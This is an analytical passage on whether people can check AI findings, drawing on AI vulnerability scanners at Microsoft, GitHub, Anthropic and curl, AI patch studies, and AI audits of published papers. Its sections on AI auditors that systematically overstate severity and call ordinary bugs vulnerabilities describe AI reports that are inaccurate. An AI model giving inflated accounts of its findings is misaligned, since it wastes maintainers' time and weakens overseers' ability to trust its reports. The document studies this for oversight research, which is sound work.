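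A good critique can make a finding much easier for an expert to check. The Windows flaw that needs only two packets involved code in six files, so following the whole chain would be laborious. But the same software handled the same kind of data correctly elsewhere, and Microsoft calls that contrast the strongest evidence that the bug was real. A reviewer could compare the two passages and see what the faulty one lacked.

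Plausible writing makes reports harder to check. Stenberg describes many current reports as polished and professional but often wrong about security. They take longer to assess than the earlier invented ones because nobody can dismiss them at a glance, and he and his colleagues spend between hours and days judging each one. Better AI auditors can therefore increase the time people spend on each report, even as fewer of the reports are nonsense.

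### A second AI that disputes the first

The weakest check involves no human. One AI system flags a flaw, a second argues that it isn't real, and the flag stands if the second system can't refute it. Microsoft reasons that a flag is more credible once another model has tried and failed to refute it. That is right, but how much more credible depends on how well the second model refutes false alarms.

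The auditor in the earlier table raised 80 correct flags and 495 false alarms when 1% of items were flawed. Suppose a second model refutes 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly refutes 10% of the correct flags. That leaves 72 correct flags and 99 false alarms, so precision rises from 14% to 42%. If the second model shares most of the first one's misunderstandings and refutes only 20% of the false alarms, 396 remain and precision rises only to 15%. In both cases, the second model also removes eight correct flags before a person can review them.

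AI judges do miss things that matter here. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications for programs, some of which left out assumptions or accepted wrong outputs. AI judges failed to notice a quarter of these failures. A dispute between models is therefore a reasonable way to decide which flags people should look at first, and a poor reason to skip looking. (Debate theory, which a later section takes up, asks when the honest side can be expected to win.)

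### Combining the checks

Microsoft's system, codenamed MDASH, uses the weak checks to save effort on the strong ones. It runs more than 100 specialised AI agents on several different models. After a first stage that maps the code and the ways an attacker might reach it, the system works in four steps:

1. Auditor agents *scan* the code and write up suspected flaws with their evidence.
2. Other agents *debate* each one, arguing for and against the claim that an attacker could reach and use it. Microsoft calls this validation.
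3. The system merges flags that describe the same flaw.
4. Further agents try to *reproduce* the flaw by building an input that triggers it and running the program, with AddressSanitizer or a similar detector where one applies.

The last step can require a lot of specialised knowledge. For a Windows component that reads log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote an extension that encodes the files' exact layout, so the system could build a log file that passes the early checks and reaches the suspect code. Without such a proof, they write, a finding is just another entry on the triage backlog. For some kinds of bug, no reproducer can be built, and the debate is the last check before a person reads the report.

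In one run on an unpublished practice driver, MDASH found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted and raised no false alarms. On older versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components, it rediscovered 34 of the 35 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. Microsoft warns that this doesn't predict the same success on future bugs. MDASH also helped Microsoft's engineers find 16 new vulnerabilities, four of them critical, which the company had fixed by its May 2026 patches.

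GitHub, which Microsoft owns, then tried the approach on other people's software. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026) in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. According to a Chinese-language news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's security lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then spent about two days per project checking the remaining problems by hand, and they worked out a fix for each before contacting the maintainers.

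By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and shipped 14 of the fixes in releases. Fixing a flaw in effect confirms it, so more than half the reports had passed a further check by people with no stake in the scanner. The others may have been waiting their turn. The scanner's output needed a lot of sorting to reach the reports the organisers thought worth a maintainer's time. The drop from thousands of flags to 99 does not measure the scanner's precision, because the discarded flags included duplicates as well as false alarms.

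### Where checking stops being easy

A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, told the organisers that the bottleneck was no longer finding vulnerabilities but fixing them. AI systems can write fixes too, but people can't check a fix the way they check a flaw, which a single bad input can prove. Rerunning the reproducer tests only that one input, while a correct fix has to stop every input that could exploit the flaw and leave the program's proper behaviour unchanged.

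In *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the password-manager company 1Password tested how well GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could fix six recent vulnerabilities in software such as Linux and Chrome. Each fix required changes in several places, and each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability. The researchers varied the working environment and the prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the right repair. They dropped 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. They had predicted a success rate above 67%, but the actual rate was 26%.

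Trail of Bits, a security company, published a critical review of the study in September. Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises the objections. Some prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and the study used only default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. Trail of Bits also counted the patches that blocked the attack supplied with the task, and got a far higher number.

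| What the figure counts | Share of patches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour intact | 26.0% | 1Password |
| Flaw fixed, but unrelated behaviour changed | 20.1% | 1Password |
| Flaw left open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% | 1Password |
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour intact, correct guidance only | 31% | 1Password |
| Flaw fixed, other behaviour intact, incorrect guidance | 15% | 1Password |
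| Supplied attack blocked | 86% (2,634 of 3,067) | Trail of Bits |

Even with vetted, correct guidance, the models succeeded only 31% of the time, so the misleading prompts don't fully explain the failures. The objections about testing and reasoning settings are harder to answer. 1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited the tools. CyberScoop also notes that the study left out stronger models, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, and models have improved since then.

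The 86%, by contrast, comes from a much easier test. Trail of Bits itself says the figure is far too generous as a measure of repair, since a patch can block one attack without fixing the flaw. For example, Spring AI, a software toolkit, passed user input to a component that could run it as code. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted version. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input instead, which may stop the known attack but leaves the dangerous component reachable in other ways. Over a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw had a weakness of this sort.

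*PatchBench*, a separate benchmark that Wheeler describes, gives a better idea of ordinary performance. It covers various vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and its designers took steps to counter memorised fixes and to check that each patch repaired the flaw itself and didn't just block the example attack. AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best system solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any system.

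None of these numbers has a proper human comparison. flyingpenguin's hostile post *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* criticizes the 26% figure for this and adds that the first human fix was also defective in the two projects where the study allowed a check. Two cases are far too few to set a baseline, but they suggest that experts also find such repairs difficult.

The patches were hard to judge, which is the more troubling result for oversight. In a passage Wheeler quotes, 1Password's researchers argue that anyone who understands a complex vulnerability well enough to evaluate a patch with confidence usually understands it well enough to write one. If so, the usual argument for AI assistance, that checking work is easier than producing it, fails for this kind of work. Anthropic advised 1Password to rely more on running the patched code than on reading it, and to keep experts as the final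 reviewers. Formal proof could also help, but proving that the program never crashes would not be enough, because a patch that made the program reject every input would meet that standard.

### What triage costs

Even when each finding is easy to check, checking all of them can be expensive. Stenberg's slides include an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes.

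Contrast Security has products to sell, and the half hour is an assumption, but maintainers report similar or longer times. A maintainer of ImageMagick, another project in the GitHub pilot, said that just reading and understanding a security report usually took between 30 minutes and an hour, and Stenberg's figure for curl is higher. A company could save money by reviewing only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated high severity, which would cost about $36,000 at the same rate. But it would then be relying on the AI's severity ratings, which are among the less dependable parts of its output.

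The cost of each confirmed flaw is

(scanning cost per flag + triage cost per flag) / precision.

In Contrast Security's example, scanning costs about 9 cents per flag and triage about $36. Finding and confirming a real flaw therefore costs about $257 if 14% of flags are real, and about $41 if 87% are. Making the scan free would save less than a dollar per real flaw in either case. A reproducer (a test that triggers the flaw) helps far more, because it shortens the check and removes many false alarms before anyone reads them.

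Anyone can scan an open-source project for a few hundred dollars and send the results to volunteers, who then do the harder work of checking them. Maintainers also receive duplicate findings, because several people often run the same tools on the same code. curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, after receiving a large number of worthless ones. The quality of reports has since recovered, but the volume has stayed high, and Stenberg expects it to grow. In the GitHub pilot, Microsoft's researchers did much of the checking themselves. That is feasible for six projects, but covering the rest of the world's open-source software would take many more researchers.

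## Confirmation rates in large software audits

Anthropic faces the same shortage of people to check findings. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes a running count of how many findings have been confirmed. The maintainers of curl judge every report they receive and publish their verdicts too.

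Outside firms judged 94% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed to be valid, while curl's maintainers accepted only 11% of a recent batch as vulnerabilities. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of a correct finding.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The count that Anthropic published on 2 November 2026 covers a year of findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings |
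|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Sent to maintainers after this review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| All reports sent to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to review some of these candidates. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November, they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and rejected 367.

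Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without the outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. The reports are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. Many findings that the firms had confirmed had not yet been reported because Anthropic lacked the capacity. An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer has replied, so the 3,635 acknowledged reports are not necessarily confirmed flaws.

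Only 12% of the reported flaws have a patch, but this is weak evidence of how many are real, because patches take time. The share was 6% on 22 May, when Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. Some maintainers have asked the company to send reports more slowly, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic considers the number of patches a slower but more reliable indicator of impact than the number of valid findings.

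Review is falling further behind the discovery of candidate vulnerabilities. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. The November count has nearly 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews.

### What "valid" includes

On the dashboard, a finding is valid if the reviewing firm concludes that the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it. Valid findings also include "won't fix" flaws, which are real but which the maintainers are unlikely to repair, perhaps because the faulty code is hard to reach or because the project never promised to withstand that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these flaws because it relies on the firms' verdicts and learns what the maintainers think only after they have read the report. It adds that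 a firm may also get a verdict wrong.

This definition is useful for checking whether the model reports flaws that don't exist, which it rarely does in the findings the firms have seen. It is less useful to maintainers, who want to know how many reports will identify a danger they didn't know about and need to remove.

*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a trial of OSS Scanner, the service that later found a serious flaw in curl. Professional security testers assessed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical, from 48 projects. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. The scanner's precision was therefore 99% if duplicates count as correct and 88% if they don't.

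### Why the rate doesn't extend to the other candidates

The 94.2% confirmation rate can't simply be applied to all 37,966 candidates to conclude that Claude has found almost 36,000 real flaws, because the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or highly severe, so the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed are probably less severe on average. They may also be less certain, because a model that has built a working attack has strong evidence for a high rating, while a low rating may reflect only a suspicion about a line of code. On the other hand, a claim of a severe flaw leaves more room for exaggeration, so the unreviewed candidates could conceivably be more accurate.

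Without an assumption about those candidates, the review establishes very little about the whole set:

| Share of unreviewed candidates that are real | Precision over all 37,966 |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half | 57% |
| All | 99% |

Anthropic could narrow this range by having the firms review 400 of the remaining candidates, chosen at random. The firms could then estimate what share of the rest are real flaws to within about five percentage points, not counting errors in their own verdicts. This would take only about a sixteenth as many reviews as they have already done. The dashboard does not include such a sample.

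By Anthropic's May update on Glasswing, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 findings high or critical, and reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them. They confirmed 62.4% of those as real and high or critical in severity. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and projected nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities. This is safer than extending the 94.2% to everything, because it covers only findings with similar ratings, but it still assumes that the 1,752 were typical of that group.

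### curl before the November batch

curl's record is much smaller, but its maintainers know the code and have to live with their verdicts. They also apply a stricter standard, because they ask of each report whether it describes a *vulnerability*, meaning a flaw that could compromise somebody's security.

In March 2026, the month after curl ended its reward scheme because of worthless AI-written reports, its maintainers returned to HackerOne and found that the reports had changed. *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) puts the share of the new reports that proved to be vulnerabilities at 15–16%, equal to or slightly above the level in 2024, before AI reports arrived in large numbers.

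That earlier level is one of the few human baselines. Even when people wrote nearly all the reports, curl's maintainers decided that at least five out of six did not describe vulnerabilities. A low confirmation rate is normal for a project that accepts vulnerability reports from anyone, and the AI-assisted reports of spring 2026 were about as precise as the human ones had been.

Reports were also arriving at about double the rate of 2025, when the rate had itself more than doubled, so the same precision produced many more real vulnerabilities. In April, Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 in 2026. By 17 November the team had already confirmed 81, according to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Curl had published 188 in its entire history up to May.

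The work exhausted the maintainers. They refused all vulnerability reports in July, and since late October they have asked people to file minor ones in public, where others can help. This also lets anyone read those reports, follow the maintainers' reasoning and dispute a verdict. The firms' verdicts on Anthropic's findings are much harder to examine because most of the flaws are still secret.

In May, a Mythos scan of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one turned out to be a vulnerability. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published on daniel.haxx.se, reports that curl's security team classed one of the other four as an ordinary bug and three as false alarms that described limitations already stated in curl's documentation. In those three cases, the model had read the code correctly but misjudged what curl promises its users.

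The same report listed about twenty other bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them. So even in May, the model was much better at detecting bugs than at identifying which ones were security problems.

### The 45 reports of November

The best illustration is a batch of findings that curl received on 5 November. The project had enrolled in OSS Scanner at the end of October, and the scanner's first e-mail reported 45 security vulnerabilities, of which the model rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. Each came with its own report and reproducer, and many with a suggested patch. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that enrolled projects receive findings directly from the model, with no human review, so the batch comes close to what Schneier and Lie had asked to see.

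Stenberg filed the reports one by one over several days, to spare his colleagues, and the maintainers reached an initial verdict on all 45 within two weeks. daniel.haxx.se gives the result:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong way round | 1 | 2% |

The last report described a vulnerability in code that was correct, and its suggested replacement would have introduced that vulnerability. A maintainer who applied every suggestion without checking would have fixed many bugs but also created a security hole.

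The scanner's precision depends on what counts as a correct flag. If a flag has to be a vulnerability, as the e-mail claimed, precision is 5/45, or 11%. If any real problem in the code counts, the 36 ordinary bugs are included and precision is 41/45, or 91%. The lower figure matters for deciding whether to rush out a security release, because 40 of the 45 reports would have been a distraction, while the higher one is useful for improving the software in general.

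Stenberg's own conclusion was that the reports were of high quality but much too eager to call bugs vulnerabilities. A comparison with the other reports curl received in 2026 supports both halves of this:

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| All reports, 2026 (approximate) | 15–16% | 58–59% |
| Mythos, May (5 reports) | 20% | 40% |
| OSS Scanner, November (45 reports) | 11% | 91% |

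The scanner did slightly worse than the average reporter when judged by vulnerabilities, but far better when judged by all real problems. Only 4 of its 45 reports were worthless or harmful, compared with roughly four in ten of the others. The top row adds the spring figure for vulnerabilities to the average share of ordinary bugs earlier in the year, 43%, so the periods may not match exactly. The May row has too few reports to be strong evidence.

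Two circumstances lowered the 11% figure. The maintainers had recently tightened their criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities and now class far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs more often, so some of the 36 would probably have passed as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Curl is also an unusually hard target. By May, other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in under a year, and more scans followed. With few serious flaws left to find, precision would fall.

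Many of the bugs were also unlikely to come up in ordinary use. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg describes a trend of AI models combining options in sequences that no real program is likely to use and treating the odd result as a vulnerability. Users had never run into the problems in the November batch. Finding them still improves curl, but Stenberg called the batch trivial in severity and wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if later batches were similar.

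### How far the two records disagree

Under the dashboard's rules, a real bug counts as valid even if the maintainers don't consider it a threat. A firm reviewing curl's 45 reports under those rules would therefore probably have counted most of the ordinary bugs as valid, so the figure to compare with Anthropic's 94% is closer to 91% than to 11%.

A gap of three percentage points in a batch this small is almost no evidence of a real difference. If 94.2% of the scanner's flags were real problems, a batch of 45 would still contain four or more false ones about a quarter of the time.

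The two records are not exactly comparable, because the firms are supposed to identify security flaws and might have dismissed some of curl's ordinary bugs as irrelevant. In that case, they would have confirmed between 11% and 91% of the 45 curl findings. The firms also concentrate on severe findings, while nothing in curl's batch was rated above medium. Still, both records broadly support the conclusion that when Claude says something is wrong with a piece of code, something usually is wrong.

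Confirmation rates don't show how many of the findings matter. curl's maintainers have answered that question for their own project. The dashboard has no comparable number, because it counts both critical holes and bugs that nobody intends to fix as "valid". Its 733 public vulnerability identifiers don't provide one either, since one flaw can have two identifiers and some maintainers fix flaws without issuing any.

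This matters for premise 2, that people can confirm what an AI points out. curl's maintainers could do so in under two weeks with the help of reproducers. For most of the 45, though, they accepted that the code was wrong but disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Reproducers could not settle that, because the danger depends on how people use the software and what its authors have promised. An overseer judging AI work would often face similar questions.

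### Inflated severity ratings

Claude's severity ratings have the same weakness. By May, reviewers had upheld only about 69% of the high or critical ratings that Mythos Preview gave to flaws that proved real.

Maintainers are stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings where both were public. He reports that Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

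Part of this gap would exist even if Claude's ratings were unbiased. In May it had rated only 27% of all its findings high or critical, so the 91.5% reflects Anthropic's decision to have the most alarming findings checked and reported first. Suppose a teacher marks a thousand essays, some a little too generously and others a little too harshly. If a colleague re-marks only the fifty with the highest marks, the new marks will be lower on average, because the top fifty include many essays the teacher happened to overrate. Choosing findings by their severity rating has the same effect.

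curl's November batch suggests that selection is not the whole explanation. There was no pile of high ratings to choose from, and the maintainers still lowered 41 of the 45 ratings and raised none. They reduced the single medium finding to low, left four at low, and decided that the remaining 40 had no security impact at all. The higher bar at curl accounts for some of this.

Human reporters exaggerate too. Stenberg writes that he has almost never known a researcher to understate a problem, and that people also struggle to tell bugs from vulnerabilities. AI systems may have picked up both habits from the reports they were trained on, but we can't test that with these records.

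Better instructions might help. Garrity suspects that Claude rates severity with a generic prompt instead of one written by a specialist. According to Pogorelec, OSS Scanner lets maintainers specify which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity. If the errors come mainly from misjudging what a project promises, that information should remove many of them.

Overrating findings wastes time, but underrating a flaw would be worse for oversight, because people who check only the top of the list would never see it. The records contain little information about underrating because people rarely review findings rated low. The November e-mail to curl also contained 23 bugs that the model had not classified as vulnerabilities, which the maintainers had not yet analysed when Stenberg published his figures. If several turn out to be security flaws, the ratings are unreliable in both directions.

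### VulnCheck's doubts about the ledger

Alongside the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that the ledger casts doubt on the 94.2%. It counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the November ledger, compared with more than 1,650 marked as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck has a commercial interest, since it sells independent assessments of which vulnerabilities matter, but its figures come from public records that others can check.

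Duplicates are the largest group but the weakest argument, because a bug is no less real when another of Anthropic's findings also describes it. If 1,654 of the 6,009 valid findings were duplicates, removing them from both the valid and the reviewed findings would leave 4,355 valid out of 4,722 reviewed, a rate of 92%. Duplicates do inflate the number of flaws that Claude appears to have found. Anthropic acknowledged this in November, when it stopped counting many of them, which lowered its total of reported vulnerabilities.

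Withdrawals are more relevant, because some may be false alarms that the firms had judged valid. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it repeats a known issue, or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. Even if all 419 withdrawn entries were such false alarms, the rate would drop only to 88%.

VulnCheck's complaint that the records don't match is better supported. Between early September and November, the number of patched flaws on the dashboard rose from 421 to 629, while the number marked as fixed in the ledger rose only from 202 to 217, although both are supposed to describe the same programme. The ledger is probably the incomplete one, since VulnCheck itself has traced 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. That undermines VulnCheck's use of the 217 as a measure of failure, but it also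 means outsiders cannot yet rely on the ledger to audit the dashboard.

VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. This is a poor test of whether the flaws were serious, because Anthropic reports them privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them.

### Firefox and Cloudflare

Other projects report many more flaws than curl does. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Firefox's own developers considered these flaws worth fixing, which is stronger confirmation than a hired firm's verdict.

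However, Anthropic's account doesn't indicate how many flags Mozilla's engineers looked at to find the 271 in Firefox, so precision can't be calculated. It would be 90% if they looked at 300 flags and 9% if they looked at 3,000. The account also doesn't indicate how many of the 271 an equally determined search with the older model would have found.

Cloudflare used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considers the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people on the same kind of work, but Anthropic reports it only as the team's opinion and gives no false-alarm rate for either the model or the testers.

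In the same spring, the same model found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox and one in curl. Firefox is a far larger program, and curl had already been through many AI scans. To predict how an AI auditor will do on new work, a supervisor therefore has to know how much scrutiny that work has had. Unreviewed AI-written code would probably resemble neither project.

### Flaws that nobody has found

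All these percentages measure precision. None measures recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the code contains.

curl's summer shows how misleading an auditor's silence can be. On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security scanner showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own AI system on the code and had submitted 29 reports by the next day. Six of its discoveries became published vulnerabilities within about a week, according to Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort chose the comparison to flatter AISLE's product, but the order of events is on public record.

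The HIGH-rated memory flaw that OSS Scanner found followed in September, and the October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities in all. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits AISLE with 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual has ever found there. AISLE's engineers check and support their system's findings, so this total reflects their work as well as the model's. The November batch then added five vulnerabilities. The empty lists of August therefore did not mean that curl was free of vulnerabilities.

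The May report from Mythos is a similar but less certain warning. The scan covered HTTP/2, a protocol for web traffic, and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities. In September, OSS Scanner found a memory-safety error in curl's handling of HTTP/2. If the error was already in the code in May, the model missed one of curl's worst flaws in years, but the error may have been added after the scan.

Field records can support a rough estimate of what remains, by a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose two auditors search the same code independently. The first finds *n*₁ flaws, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear on both lists. If each flaw is equally easy to find, the total is about

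*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

With 30 flaws on one list, 20 on the other and 6 on both, the estimated total is 100 flaws. The auditors have found 44 different flaws between them, so an estimated 56 remain unfound.

AI auditors, however, are not independent. They learn from similar data and tend to notice similar things, so their lists overlap more. If the two lists shared 12 flaws instead of 6, the estimate would fall to 50, and the code would look much safer only because both auditors had the same blind spots. Stenberg already sees signs of this overlap in curl's reports, which now include duplicates more detailed than separate human authors would produce.

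He also observed in May that AI tools had found many more errors in curl than earlier tools had, but only of familiar kinds. Perhaps curl contains no unfamiliar kinds, or perhaps neither the AI systems nor the people who check their reports would recognise one. Counting confirmed findings can't show which explanation is right.

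## Confirmation rates in audits of published papers and proofs

curl's maintainers could run a program to see whether most of the reported bugs were real. Someone who doubts a step in a published proof usually has nothing to run and has to work through the argument. Audits of the scientific literature still report high confirmation rates, from 83% to 100%. But they rest on far fewer flags than the software audits, and the people who ran each audit usually did the checking as well.

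### An audit of 2,500 machine-learning papers

In the most thorough audit, *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) examined papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. They looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and tables that contradict the text, and ignored matters of judgement such as novelty.

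Their checker used OpenAI's GPT-5 in two stages. In the first, the model read a paper and listed its mistakes. In the second, it reviewed the list, removed the flags it took to be false alarms, and marked some of the rest as *substantive*, meaning that the mistake might change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. Checking a paper cost less than 50 cents.

The checker raised an average of 4.66 flags per paper on 2,500 randomly chosen papers, and more than half of the flags concerned mathematics or formulas. About 27% of the papers had at least one substantive flag, and 99.2% had at least one flag of any kind. The last figure led to a Chinese headline that 99.2% of top journals have problems (程, 2026, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*). With nearly five flags per paper, most of the papers probably contain a real mistake, but in many of them it may be no worse than a reference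 to the wrong figure.

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with a substantive flag and divided them among themselves. They judged all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The 53 false alarms typically came from misread pages or unusual notation. In one case, the software that converted a paper to text dropped a square root sign, so the checker flagged a formula that was correct in the paper. Another paper clearly defined *Z* as a list of probabilities, but the checker took it to be something else, perhaps because other papers use the letter differently.

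To measure recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, doing best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%). Newer systems do better. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports that the best system it tested found 71 of 100 planted errors, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports 99% for a model from July 2026.

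The two measurements change the estimate of real mistakes in opposite directions. False alarms make 4.66 flags per paper too high an estimate, and missed mistakes make it too low. Correcting for both gives

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 real mistakes per paper.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that the precision in the 60 papers holds for the rest and that planted mistakes are as easy to find as natural ones.

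### A theorem that turned out to be false

One confirmed mistake shows how the AI and the human reviewer each contributed. A 2021 ICLR paper described a neural network that turns a graph, here a set of nodes joined by arrows, into a single output. Its Theorem 1 stated that the network is *injective* if the functions it is built from are injective. An injective network never gives two different graphs the same output.

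The network computes a value for each node in each layer. It then pools the values of the terminal nodes (those with no outgoing arrows) from all layers, including their starting values, and applies a function *R* to the pool. According to the proof, if two graphs have the same output, *R* must have received the same values from both, so both must have the same terminal nodes with the same values in every layer.

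The checker flagged that last inference. *R* receives an unordered collection, so equal outputs show only that the two collections contain the same values. A value could have come from a different node or layer in each graph.

The human reviewer then looked for and found a case where this happens. Each graph has two nodes and no edges, and the network has a single layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

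| | Starting values | Values after the layer | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graph | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| Other graph | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

The graphs are different, but *R* receives the same pool from both and so gives the same output. The layer meets the theorem's condition because it never maps two different values to the same one, so the theorem is false.

The AI had claimed only that the proof had a gap. The reviewer showed that no better proof could fill it by producing a counterexample that anyone can check in a minute. This supports premise 2, that people can confirm what an AI points out, although this reviewer had the skill to construct a counterexample.

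### How far the 83% can be trusted

All 60 papers in the precision test came from the 27% with a substantive flag. Flags in the other papers could be more accurate, since a mismatch between two numbers is hard to get wrong, or less accurate, if more of them come from badly converted text. Checking 60 of those other papers as well would have shown which is true.

Bianchi and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they were judging their own checker. They are qualified to do so, and many of the flags involve simple algebra. The risk of confirming a false flag is greater when the flag is difficult, because a persuasive explanation from the AI could convince a reviewer. Bianchi and colleagues could have tested for this by mixing in invented flags and counting how many the reviewers confirmed.

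Using the original authors' corrections as the answer key avoids this conflict of interest but creates the opposite bias. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests AI systems on mathematics papers whose authors later announced that they had fixed an error. If a system flags a real mistake that the author never noticed or mentioned, it is counted as a false alarm, so the measured precision is a minimum.

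Most of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed were minor. The reviewers considered 86 of the 263 substantive, and the AI chose 76, with 62 in common:

| Confirmed mistakes | Reviewer: substantive | Reviewer: minor |
|---|---|---|
| AI: substantive | 62 | 14 |
| AI: minor | 24 | 163 |

The reviewers thus agreed with 82% of the AI's substantive labels on flags that were real. Bianchi and colleagues don't report how many of the 53 false alarms the AI had also labelled substantive, so the share of all its substantive flags that were both real and serious could be anywhere from 48% (62 of 129, if all 53 were labelled substantive) to 82% (if none were).

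The 24 mistakes in the lower left are more worrying for oversight. The AI rated as minor 28% of the mistakes that the reviewers thought substantive. One was a false claim that multiplying two matrices of a certain kind always gives another of that kind. A supervisor who read only the flags the AI rated substantive would have missed it. The ratings are partly subjective, though, and the human reviewers also disagreed with each other.

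Some of the mistakes were serious. A 2020 paper on optimal control compared a policy that always picks one action with a policy that picks at random from a continuous range. The proof relied on the ratio of their probabilities, but this ratio is undefined because the random policy has zero probability of picking any single action. The error invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

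All these papers had passed peer review, so the mistakes count as flaws that humans missed. But reviewers work under heavy time pressure, and few check every cross-reference. Most of the 263 mistakes therefore show that AI can do checking that people don't have time for. The graph theorem and the optimal control proof are better evidence that AI can catch errors in arguments that reviewers had reason to examine.

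The checker also proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers judged 157 of those fixes correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes and 65% of all the confirmed mistakes. The abstract wrongly gives 75.8% as the share of mistakes that were correctly fixed.

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that papers are getting worse, because the average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The number also rose when they checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices don't explain it. But they give a single precision figure for all years, so more false alarms in recent papers could account for part of the rise.

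### Smaller audits

Castillo-Ramirez, who learned that the proof of his own Theorem 17 was faulty, had AI check a few dozen published papers in his areas of mathematics. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself.

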